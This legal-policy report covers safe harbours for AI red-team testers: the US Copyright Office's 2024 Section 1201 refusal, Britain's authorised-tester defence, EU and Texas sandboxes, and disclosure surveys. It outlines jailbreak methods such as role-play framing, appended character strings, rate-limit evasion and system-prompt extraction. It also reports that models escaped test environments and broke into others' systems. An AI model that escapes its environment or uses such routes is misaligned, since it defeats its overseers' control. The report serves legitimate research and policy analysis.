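Jonathan Weiss filed the petition that became Class 4 of the ninth review. He asked for an exemption to bypass access controls on generative AI models, solely for research on bias and with measures to prevent misuse. He proposed no regulatory wording, did not file in the first round of comments and did not speak at the hearing. Organisations with more experience of the procedure made most of the argument after that. They included HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for laws that protect security research, and OpenPolicy, which represents technology companies to governments. Academics including Klyman and Longpre joined in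 the reply round.

These supporters wanted a much broader exemption than Weiss had requested, one that also protected research on discrimination, sexual imagery, synthetic content and copyright infringement, and covered AI systems that don't generate anything. They first called this work "alignment" research and later, at the academics' suggestion, "trustworthiness" research. To illustrate the gap in the existing exemption, the Hacking Policy Council cited tests that make a system discriminate or produce synthetic child abuse material. The second of these, Test C, would have remained a crime.

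Copyright interests and the software trade opposed the proposal. ACT, an association of app developers, thought it could damage "all software markets". The bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it would reach disc players and televisions, because manufacturers now build AI into them. A coalition called Joint Creators II complained that nobody had identified the digital locks that researchers needed to break. The opponents also thought it was too early to make rules about such a new technology. No major chatbot company appears on the Register's list of opponents.

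The opponents' best argument was that the Copyright Office has no power over contracts. A lawyer for Joint Creators II said at the hearing that "nothing else is going to matter" if fear of breaking a company's terms is what stops a research project.

The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office about the petition on 15 April 2024, as did Senator Mark Warner of Virginia on 24 May. Both stressed the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The NTIA went further that September and supported an exemption. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, also called the research valuable, but the statute did not let her grant an exemption for that reason. When the Office announced its refusal, Suzy Wilson, a senior lawyer there, stressed that it was no comment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope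 of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

### What the Register cut from the class

Before analysing the petition, Perlmutter narrowed it to what the evidence covered, namely computer programs that form part of generative AI systems and that users reach as an online service (hosted models, in the terms used here). Supporters had given no specific example of the ban hindering research on other kinds of AI. The evidence suggested that it did not hinder research on downloadable models, since the academics wrote in their paper that researchers favoured Meta's models because nobody could close their accounts.

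She also found a flaw in the proposed wording. The Hacking Policy Council had modelled it on the security research exemption and kept the condition that the owner or operator of the computer must authorise the work. But in every problem the supporters described, the provider had not authorised the work, so the exemption as written would have excluded nearly everyone who had asked for it.

The petitioners did fairly well on the other preliminary questions. The U.S. Copyright Office thought that some programs in a chatbot service, such as its interface and filters, were probably under copyright, although whether a model itself can be copyrighted is unsettled. Perlmutter doubted that users ever reach the model, since other software passes messages between them. If testing did amount to copying, she thought all four parts of the fair use test would favour the researchers. But the petition failed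 because she did not believe that Section 1201 was preventing the researchers' testing.

### Account checks

Supporters argued that AI companies control access by requiring accounts, and that researchers bypass this control when they sign up intending to break the terms, open a new account after a ban or borrow a colleague's login.

Perlmutter agreed that a login is a textbook access control, but a person who types in a valid password has used it as its designers intended. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question take the same view. In the leading case, from New York in 2004, a company had entered a competitor's online service with a password issued to somebody else. The judge held that this was not circumvention because the company had not bypassed the login in its "gatekeeping capacity". Later courts reached similar results where people had obtained access by deception.

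On this reasoning, a banned tester who registers again with another email address does not breach Section 1201. Perlmutter added that the conduct lay outside her powers and that she was not approving it. Returning after a ban still carries a risk under the CFAA.

### Rate limits

A rate limit stops a user who sends too many prompts too quickly. This can seriously hinder anyone who needs thousands of trials to measure how often a model fails. Supporters said researchers deal with it through "backoff", where a program waits a little longer after each refusal, or by sending requests from changing internet addresses.

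Perlmutter did not think a rate limit was an access control, because the definition requires a user to apply some information or process to gain access, and a rate limit only requires the user to refrain from doing something. She regarded backoff as closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and noted that OpenAI's documentation showed developers how to use it.

Her conclusion on changing addresses is weaker. She called the evidence thin and relied on one decision from a federal court in Indiana, where the plaintiff's website had blocked traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court rejected the claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers. The decision helps testers, but another judge might treat a service that requires a login differently from a website that anyone can visit.

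### Safeguards and jailbreak prompts

The most important question for Test A is whether a jailbreak prompt breaks a digital lock. Perlmutter sorted safeguards into three kinds: separate filters that check prompts or answers, hidden instructions added to each prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text.

She found that none of them effectively controls access to a work, because a user doesn't have to supply anything special, such as a key, to get an answer, and a "near infinite variety" of prompts will pass the filters. The safeguards also separate harmful requests from acceptable ones imprecisely. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters failed to stop 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. In another, a set of safeguards blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones.

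Her argument would apply even if the safeguards were strong, which matters because a weak lock still counts as a lock. A filter screens what a person asks for, whereas a lock controls whether the person may enter. Even a much more accurate filter would not be a lock, because it still would not require a password.

Even if a safeguard counted as an access control, Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak would circumvent it, because the system processes a cleverly worded prompt like any other. In one example from the record, a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered it when the researcher framed it as a role-play. The technique most like traditional lock-breaking was adding a string of seemingly random characters to a forbidden request to get it past the model's training, and she thought even this might not count as circumvention.

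She took the same view of fine-tuning, in which a customer continues a model's training on new data and may weaken its safety training. Researchers had shown that this can happen by accident with harmless data, so it would be odd to treat the safety training as a lock.

### Why the Register blamed the platforms

Perlmutter concluded that the harm came from companies' control over their own services, not from technical locks. An exemption from Section 1201 would not stop a provider from suspending an account, refusing to sell more usage, changing a model in the middle of a study or not disclosing which model is answering.

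Perlmutter took the supporters' evidence as a reason to think that an exemption would not solve the problem. Longpre and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal asked companies to protect testers' accounts as well as to promise not to sue, had written that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions.

The rest of the evidence was no more convincing. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension, but it did not say that fear of Section 1201, or of any law, had held it back. It had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any incident. The artist whom Midjourney kept banning opened two more accounts and finished the project, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened a Section 1201 claim. Perlmutter also faulted the claim that bans cost testers hundreds of dollars, partly because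 nobody had compared that sum with a typical research budget, though this seems a little unfair to the artist, who had no research budget.

The chilling effect was the hardest thing to prove. The academics asserted that fear of the statute discouraged research, but they named no project that anyone had dropped because of it. Research that never happened leaves little evidence, and Perlmutter accepted that petitioners need not produce a threatening letter. She still wanted an objective reason for the fear, and she had just explained why she saw none. Her demand was reasonable on this point, because a few signed statements from researchers who had abandoned particular projects on a lawyer's advice would have been easy to collect and hard to dismiss.

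### Where the telecommunications agency disagreed

The NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about the hidden instructions that a provider adds to each conversation. The NTIA considered it circumvention to use a jailbreak prompt to extract those instructions from a model that the provider has trained not to reveal them.

Extracting a model's hidden instructions makes a stronger case for liability than an ordinary jailbreak does, because the instructions are an existing text that the provider wrote and might be able to copyright, and the model's training stands between that text and the user. Perlmutter said in one sentence that jailbreaking, as the record described it, was unlikely to count as circumvention, and did not discuss the difference between extracting a stored text and prompting a new one. Testers therefore have reason to treat extraction as the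 least settled part of the 2024 decision, as it also is under the CFAA.

The NTIA also gave more weight to the chilling effect. It reasoned that researchers who break a contract face a smaller penalty than those who violate Section 1201, so the statute can deter people even where a contract already forbids the work. That is correct, but it matters only if the statute applies.

The NTIA proposed dropping the condition about authorisation to make the exemption useful for hosted models. Perlmutter had serious reservations. Earlier exemptions generally let people bypass digital locks on things they had lawfully acquired or could lawfully use, but this one would have applied mainly to other people's servers. She thought she would have to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to providers of large volumes of queries, which might make it harder for them to offer free or cheap services.

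As a fallback, the NTIA asked her to read the security research exemption broadly, so that a biased output could count as a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. She also pointed out that its condition on lawful acquisition or authorisation would still have excluded most of the researchers concerned.

### How the refusal helped testers, and its weight in court

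In weighing the fifth factor, Perlmutter warned that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that anyone outside it was breaking the law. If the Office had exempted good-faith trustworthiness research on chatbots, a company could have argued that a curious customer or a journalist who typed the same prompt for another reason had committed circumvention, since otherwise nobody would have needed the exemption. The refusal avoids that inference and lets every user benefit from her reading of the law.

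Her reading doesn't bind a court. The Librarian's exemptions are binding regulations, but the reasons for a refusal are an agency's opinion of what a statute means. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in June 2024, federal judges must decide such questions for themselves, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* (2026) makes much the same point about the Office's report on AI training, which would not bind courts but could influence them.

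Perlmutter's opinion should carry some weight because she applied the statutory definitions to particular techniques and cited court decisions, and an agency that wanted the exemption agreed with her on two of the three kinds of measure. But she hedged nearly every conclusion with words such as "unlikely" or "on this record", and a company suing a tester would bring its own evidence.

The Register of Copyrights' published opinion would also help a tester who lost a lawsuit under Section 1201. A court may reduce or cancel damages if the tester had no reason to believe that the conduct was unlawful, and the opinion is a good basis for believing it lawful. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation, which would be difficult if the tester had relied on the opinion.

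Somebody who distributes jailbreaking software is in a weaker position. Congress provided that a determination in this rulemaking can be a defence only to claims under the ban on the act of circumvention, so an exemption would not have protected the software's author from the ban on tools. The author could still argue that jailbreaking isn't circumvention, since both bans use the same definition of the term.

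An exemption would have settled the legal question for testers in advance. Because it was refused, they still have to rely on a good argument that they can make only after somebody sues them.

### What the refusal left open

Perlmutter said that Section 1201 could apply to researchers who hacked an authentication system, for example through a back door. Supporters had mentioned that banned researchers might regain access by "some other mechanism", without saying what it was, and at the hearing the Hacking Policy Council's representative dismissed brute-force password guessing as a distraction. A tester who forges an access key or exploits a bug in a login page can't rely on the 2024 analysis, and would also be subject to the CFAA.

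Test B raises an issue that nobody argued in 2024. If the tester owns the accounts and has logged the assistant in properly, the reasoning about valid passwords should protect them, and hidden text on a web page is as much an ordinary input as a typed prompt. But if the hidden text made the assistant get past a lock, for instance by decrypting a protected file, the tester would be using the assistant to do something the statute clearly covers.

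The 2024 refusal also barely addresses AI that runs on a device, because Perlmutter had removed devices from the class for lack of evidence. Phones, cars and household appliances increasingly contain models whose weights or software the manufacturer has encrypted. Breaking that encryption is circumvention in the ordinary sense, and the existing exemption protects only people looking for security flaws. It would not protect someone who decrypts a program in a job-interview kiosk to check whether it marks down candidates with foreign accents.

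That would make a much better petition than the one she refused, because the lock is real, the researcher can lawfully buy the device, and the obstacle is the gap between security and bias research. The petitioner would still have to find researchers who wanted to do this work but held back because of the ban.

### The 2027 cycle

In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office invited AI researchers to return with better evidence and suggested that Congress might wish to act. Their first opportunity to submit that evidence is the tenth review, whose exemptions will take effect in October 2027.

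| Stage | 2024 cycle | 2027 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 8 June 2023 | 9 June 2026 |
| Last day for petitions | 25 August 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| Renewal petitions received | 38 | 43 |
| Proposed rule | 19 October 2023 | 28 October 2026 |
| Classes for full review | 7 | 10 |
| Written comments | 22 December 2023 to 19 March 2024 | 7 December 2026 to 22 March 2027 |
| Hearings | 16 to 18 April 2024 | After the written comments |
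| Exemptions in force | October 2024 to October 2027 | October 2027 to October 2030 |

Renewing an existing exemption is a shorter process. A petitioner signs a declaration that people still need the exemption and that nothing important has changed since the Office granted it. Opponents must then present new legal or factual developments rather than speculate. If the opposition is substantial, the Office treats the renewal as a new petition and asks for fresh evidence.

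The security research exemption is set to be renewed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the manufacturer Philips and the trade association AdvaMed had opposed that exemption, which a court had upheld eight weeks earlier. The Librarian still has to adopt the renewals. Renewal would leave the security research exemption unchanged, so its conditions on lawful acquisition or authorisation and its limit to security flaws would continue until 2030 unless one of the new classes changes them.

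The Office's overview of the cycle doesn't make clear whether any of the ten classes concerns AI. It names only Class 8, on the repair of computer programs, and adds that the ten include the contested medical device exemption. Researchers can check whether AI testing is being considered again in the proposed rule of 28 October, which describes each class. If nobody petitioned for an AI testing exemption by 24 August, the usual timetable would put the next chance in the summer of 2029, with any exemption starting in October 2030.

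In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, anyone with evidence for a new exemption must submit it in the first round of comments, due on 7 December 2026. Opponents reply by 22 February 2027, and supporters may answer them by 22 March but may not raise new issues or evidence then or at the hearings. The instructions allow 25 pages per submission, not counting documentary evidence, and provide a short form of up to 5,000 characters for people who only want to express support or opposition. A researcher who has given up a project because of Section 1201 would do better to put the details in the longer form, since unsupported general statements about chilling effects failed in 2024.

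Who will make the decision is less certain than usual. The Trump administration tried to remove Perlmutter in May 2025, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend an appeals court order that keeps her in office during the litigation, as Mondaq reports. Earlier that month the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, a bill that Mullin (2026) criticises in the Electronic Frontier Foundation article *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*. The bill would move powers from the Library of Congress to the Register. If those powers include the final say on exemptions, the official who now recommends them would also grant them.

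## How does a government authorise named testers or supervised trials in advance?

Testers authorised by name do not have to wonder, as they might under a class exemption, whether they are covered. Governments have mostly applied this idea to AI by supervising trials that companies run on their own products. Britain has gone further for Test C. Its Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers protect chosen testers from prosecution for making illegal images, though as of late 2026 they do not seem to have chosen any.

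### Why the test was itself a crime

In England and Wales, the main offence in Test C comes from the Protection of Children Act 1978. The offence does not require a sexual motive or any plan to share the image. The Act has its own narrow crime-prevention defence, which the defendant must prove.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced models, considers making or possessing child sexual abuse images illegal "in all contexts". According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies have therefore had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. The Home Office wrote more cautiously in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explained the new powers to Parliament, that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". This is more accurate, because a developer checking its own safeguards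 might persuade a jury that it was preventing crime, though few companies would ask their staff to risk prison on that argument.

The Home Office added that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked.

### How ministers can authorise a tester

The bill originally let ministers authorise tests only of tools for generating child abuse images. In November 2025 the government replaced that power with a wider one that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Hanson (2025) explained in *Crime and Policing Bill*, the letter announcing the change, that the new power would also cover other kinds of abuse material, such as advice on grooming techniques. The power can therefore apply to text chatbots as well as image models.

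Section 111 of the Act allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised people a defence to listed offences when they carry out "technology testing activities". These include investigating whether somebody built or adapted a tool to create illegal material, and testing whether an ordinary model could create it. The definition also covers acts done "in connection with" a test, which probably include storing the results and passing them to whoever has to fix the model.

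Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect. Ministers must also consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on anything within those bodies' powers. Once the regulations are in force, the Secretary of State can authorise a person or organisation without returning to Parliament. The Home Office defended this arrangement by comparing an authorisation to a contract or a regulator's decision, and by pointing out that the list of testers might need to change quickly.

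According to the UK government's published text of the Act, the regulations can provide for:

- conditions, which the regulations can fix or the Secretary of State can set for each tester
- changes to an authorisation, or its suspension or withdrawal
- penalties for breaking a condition, including new criminal offences punishable with a fine
- fees to recover the government's costs

The conditions do not exist yet. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records Hanson's promise to the Lords of "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". AISI expects the safeguards to stop illegal material from leaking, set clear limits on each test, and protect researchers' wellbeing. It plans to work on them with the Home Office, consulting AI companies, child safety groups, police and academics.

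The regulations must also set out what happens to an authorised tester who breaks a condition. The Home Office wanted the option of a fine for testers who fail "substantially" to comply. This suggests a careless tester might pay a fine and keep the defence to the more serious offence. But the Act does not guarantee this, and ministers could make the defence depend on obeying every condition. For a researcher facing a possible prison sentence, this may be the most important point in the regulations. A sensible rule would remove the defence only for testing outside the authorised purpose, and punish late paperwork with a fine.

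### Who can be authorised

The Act does not define who is eligible. Ministers can authorise officials in the Home Office or any other department, as well as outsiders. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a government press release, gave AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as examples of outsiders. The IWF is a charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed. AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

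Keeping the number small makes sense, because each authorised tester will hold material that could do serious harm if it leaked. It also leaves independent academics unsure whether they could be authorised. Officials have mentioned them as people to consult about the safeguards, but not as likely testers. Section 111 doesn't require ministers to accept applications, publish selection criteria, explain a refusal or hear an appeal, though the regulations could add all of these. A refused researcher could still ask a court to review the decision, but that is slow and expensive.

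The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies will need the scheme less because the Act gives them separate defences to the new offence of making or possessing a child abuse image generator.

### Which offences the defence can cover

Section 112 lists the offences. The list for England and Wales covers 12 legal provisions, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar lists.

| Material | Offences on the list for England and Wales |
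|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Making, sharing or possessing them; making, possessing or supplying an image generator |
| Guidance on abuse | Possessing a paedophile manual |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it; possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation |
| Intimate images of adults | Creating, requesting or sharing one without consent |
| Other obscene or indecent material | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

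The list omits at least one important offence. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people, with a maximum sentence of three years. An authorised tester who altered a model while studying it might have to prove one of that offence's own defences. One covers people who took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without consent, and another covers work to prevent or investigate crime. Ministers can add offences to the list with Parliament's approval, and the Home Office said it wanted this power partly in case later legislation failed to update the list.

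The list also omits hacking, data protection and copyright offences, and the regulations would not override a provider's terms of service. The Act gives testers no right to enter anyone's system, so if the government authorised a charity to test a hosted model, the provider could still close the charity's account or complain of unauthorised access. In practice, an outside tester will need the provider's agreement as well as the minister's, unless the model's weights are available to download.

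### A power in force without a defence

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but that only allowed ministers to start making regulations. As of early December, there is no sign that they have made any or that anyone has been authorised. Until they do, Test C remains as illegal as it was before the Act, and section 111 gives no defence to an organisation that begins testing.

The Act's offence of possessing a child abuse image generator was not yet in force in August 2026, and the UK government can choose its starting date by regulations. Until then, a researcher who holds such a tool without producing any illegal images with it does not commit that offence. Once it starts, that researcher will need a defence, so ministers should have the regulations on authorised testing and the first authorisations ready beforehand.

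### Should companies have to test?

Child protection groups welcomed the new power but want it to go further. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said testing "cannot be optional". The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) called for an AI bill that would require companies to test their systems before release, arguing that permitting tests is not the same as requiring them. The IWF identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

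The government has not committed to a legal requirement to test AI models. Asked about one, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied in February 2026 that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would cover developers as suppliers to critical services such as energy companies. It would therefore be a poor substitute for a duty aimed at image models.

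The IWF is right that a company with weak safeguards has little reason to volunteer for a test that would expose them. But a duty to test would make little sense before a working authorisation scheme exists, since it would force companies to commit a crime. It would also not solve the whole problem. AISI warns that checking a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of models that offenders run on their own computers. A developer's test of the original weights will not show what somebody else can do by retraining them.

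### No American equivalent

US federal law has no comparable scheme for authorising testers to generate child abuse images. The closest provision is a defence for people who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. It protects someone who comes across an image by accident but does not cover making one. No state appears to authorise named testers for this purpose either, and a state exemption would not bind federal prosecutors.

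A British authorisation would also give no protection to an engineer in California who ran the test, which limits the scheme because most leading AI developers are American. A company might have to run the whole test in Britain, with British staff and computers, and would need legal advice before sending any results to the United States.

### Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules or penalties for a participant. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with others, for AI systems not yet on the market. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but EU legislators have since reopened the Act's timetable, so companies should check the current date with their national authority. Spain started early under a 2023 decree and chose 12 high-risk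 AI systems for its first round in 2025.

The company building the system, which the Act calls the provider, applies either alone or with partners, such as a hospital that plans to use the system. The authority must publish fair selection criteria and tell applicants its decision within three months. Small companies can normally take part free of charge.

The company and the authority then agree a plan for developing and testing the system over a limited period. The authority supervises the work, advises on how to comply with the law, and helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

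While the trial lasts, the authority cannot fine the company for breaking the AI Act if the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If other regulators, such as the data protection authority, help to supervise the trial and give guidance, the same protection covers the laws they enforce. The company must still compensate anyone it harms.

At the end of a sandbox, the company can ask for written proof of what it did, and the authority writes an exit report on the results. The company can later use both to show that its system complies with the Act. The report becomes public only if the company and the authority agree, so other developers may never hear about a serious flaw found in a sandbox.

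The sandbox would be little help to an outside tester. The Act's main obligations fall on companies that build, sell or use AI systems, so someone who only types jailbreak prompts has little reason to fear its fines. The sandbox does not give outside testers access to a competitor's model or a defence to national hacking law. It also deals with systems before release, whereas outside testers usually study systems already in use. A university could take part as a company's partner, but it would then be helping with the company's plan.

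### Trials on the public

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems on real people before release, outside a sandbox. These include many systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.

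The company must register the trial and generally obtain the informed consent of the people involved, who can withdraw at any time. Qualified staff must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more. The company must report serious incidents and remains liable for any damage.

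Article 60 could let the maker of a hiring model test whether it ranks women lower before an employer relies on it. A researcher who suspects the same bias in a model already on sale cannot use Article 60, because only the company building the system can apply.

### The sandbox and testing defence in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, created a sandbox where companies can test AI systems without some of the licences or permissions that state law otherwise requires. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the sandbox. Applicants must describe the system and its intended use, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how they will deal with any harm, and show that they comply with federal AI law.

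A trial can run for up to 36 months, and the department can extend it for good cause. During that time, the state attorney general and other state agencies cannot punish a participant for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. Participants report every quarter on their system's performance, the steps they have taken to reduce risks, and the feedback they have received. The department can remove a participant whose system creates an undue risk to the public. The department also has to report to the legislature every year, and those reports should eventually show how many companies have joined.

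The programme cannot waive federal law, including the CFAA, or the Act's own bans, such as the ban on developing an AI system solely to produce child sexual abuse images. It therefore does not help with Test C.

The Act's testing defence is separate from the sandbox, and companies do not have to apply for it. A company is not liable under the Act for a violation that it discovers through testing, including red teaming, or learns of from "a developer, deployer, or other person" who believes that one has occurred. The defence can also cover a violation found through an internal review if the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

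A company can use this protection only after the attorney general accuses it of a violation. It gives companies a good reason to look for their own mistakes and welcome reports from outsiders, but it does not protect those outsiders. Someone who jailbreaks a Texas company's chatbot and reports a violation could help the company escape a penalty, and the company could still sue them for breach of contract.

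| Route | Who asks | Time limit | Relief | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing defence (not yet available) | Procedure not yet set; AI developers and charities expected | None in the Act | Defence to listed image offences | Hacking and data protection law; contracts |
| EU sandbox | Company building the system, alone or with partners | Set in the plan | No fines under the AI Act if it follows the plan and guidance | Claims for damage; criminal law |
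| EU real-world trial | Company building a high-risk system | Six months, plus up to six more | Permission to test on people before release | Claims for damage; other EU law |
| Texas sandbox | Company with a system to try out | 36 months, or longer for good cause | No state penalties under the waived rules | Federal law; the Act's own bans |

Britain is also considering sandboxes. UK Defence Journal's *Defence tech trials backed by new sandbox powers* reports that the Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech, would let ministers temporarily relax rules in any sector for supervised trials. Like the EU and Texas schemes, the British one is for people with a new product to try out.

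### Government testing by agreement

Governments also test AI models without exempting anyone from the law, by asking developers for access. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for measuring whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers can choose whether to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). AISI works similarly in Britain, and had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

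Here an official body tests a particular model with the company's permission, which resembles a named authorisation. But no company can make Test C lawful, so AISI's own staff would need the Secretary of State's authorisation to rely on the new defence.

A developer, or the developer's government, can also withdraw access. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. AISI said that month that Anthropic had not given anyone outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British government announced that AISI would again be able to evaluate leading models before release, which NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described as a reversal of American policy. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test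 latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Research before release

The EU's AI Act also excludes from its scope any research, testing or development of an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service (Article 2(8)). Companies can use this exclusion without applying to anyone, but their research must still comply with other EU law. The exclusion does not cover real-world trials, which is why Article 60 sets out a separate procedure for them.

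The exclusion is now in dispute in the European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The companies have a good textual argument if the models were unreleased. The Act defines a real-world trial as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A developer can argue that a model's escape from a test environment did not turn laboratory research into such a trial, because the model was not supposed to leave that environment.

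On the other side, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything a company did before release fell outside the Act. A developer could reply that the duty begins only once the model is on the market, and then covers risks that arose earlier. Both readings are plausible, and the answer may depend on which models the companies were testing, because the exclusion no longer covers a model once it is on sale.

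Even if the companies are right, the exclusion lifts only the AI Act's own requirements. It provides no defence under national hacking laws and does not stop the owner of a damaged system from suing. Independent testers gain even less from it, because they usually study models that have already been released.

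## Which kind of protection brings more vulnerabilities to light?

A safe harbour that protects testers from lawsuits helps users only if the testers' findings reach someone who can fix the flaws. Two American studies, from 2016 and 2017, give figures on how legal fear affects research and reporting, and Belgium has published counts of reports since it legalised uninvited testing. All of these figures concern ordinary software and devices, and none were collected to compare kinds of protection.

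### From discovery to repair

In coordinated disclosure, a tester finds a flaw, tells the vendor (the company responsible for the product), waits for the vendor to write a fix, and then publishes the finding. The law can interrupt this process at four points.

A tester may never run a test because testing the target looks legally risky. A tester who does run it may keep the finding secret, since a report is also a written admission of any rule the test broke. Or the tester may tell only the vendor, because the vendor made silence a condition of its permission. That may get the vendor's product fixed, but it doesn't help another company whose product has the same fault. The tester may also publish before a fix exists, perhaps anonymously, because a public post feels safer than an email that the vendor will pass to its lawyers.

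Protection from charges and lawsuits should matter most at the first two points. Once a tester has decided to report, the conditions attached to the protection, such as deadlines and confidentiality clauses, matter more.

### Tests that never happen

The practical way to count tests that never happened is to ask researchers which ones they gave up. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, invited 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about software flaws, and 110 gave usable answers. To avoid leading respondents, the survey placed a question about legal worries among questions about four other reasons for passing over a target, such as a lack of computing equipment or a product that few people use.

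More than 38% of respondents agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with that reason as with the other reasons, although many also rejected it strongly. About half had feared legal action, and just over half of those (about a quarter of the sample) had changed or abandoned a project as a result. Companies had threatened 22% with legal action, but only two respondents had ever been defendants in court.

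These answers are good evidence that the chilling effect exists, but poor evidence of how large it is. Only 8% of the people invited ended up in the sample, and those who had received threatening letters had more reason to reply. The survey also asked only whether something had ever happened, so a researcher who dropped one target in twenty years counts the same as one who drops a target every month. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate how many flaws went unfound.

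The respondents also answered before *Van Buren*, before the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers, and before the Copyright Office widened its security exemption in 2018 and 2021. The same questions might get less worrying answers today.

### Asking for permission

A tester gets a named authorisation only if somebody in authority agrees. No government has a long enough record of authorising AI testers to show how often that would happen, but Gamero-Garrido and colleagues measured how often companies agree. They recruited two academics and two independent researchers, all with good reputations, who emailed 75 makers of consumer electronics and software to ask permission to look for flaws in a named product. Most companies that ignored the email then got a registered letter addressed to their lawyers.

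The team excluded companies that might never have seen the request and exchanges it had cut short, which left 53 requests. Academics got permission for 13 of their 33, and independent researchers for 2 of their 20. Most companies didn't answer the independent researchers.

The gap may be partly due to which companies each group happened to approach. Only three of the independents' 20 companies had a published policy on reporting flaws, against 15 of the academics' 33, and companies with a policy seemed more willing to agree. Most of the 20 requests also came from one researcher based in the EU. A real applicant might do a little better than either group, because six companies lost interest when the team refused on principle to talk by phone. Even so, 15 approvals out of 53 is low for researchers with strong records who asked politely.

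Companies also attached conditions to 13 of the 15 approvals. Four-fifths of the companies that agreed wanted to hear about any flaws before the public did, four wanted control over what the researcher published, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. One approval took eight months to obtain.

Non-disclosure agreements stop researchers from sharing a finding with anyone but the vendor. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes flaw reports between researchers and vendors, strongly encourages vendors not to require them, because many researchers would rather leave a flaw unreported than sign one. A vendor that requires an agreement may therefore never learn of the flaw.

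The problem the study was measuring also affected the study itself. Three researchers who had agreed to send the letters withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from the companies.

### Findings kept secret or published too soon

Most researchers who find a flaw seem to report it. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016) reports a survey of 414 security researchers, about half of them in the United States. A group of companies, researchers and civil liberties organisations ran the survey after NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, brought them together. Of the researchers surveyed, 92% usually told the vendor or an intermediary, 4% usually went straight to the public, and 4% usually told nobody.

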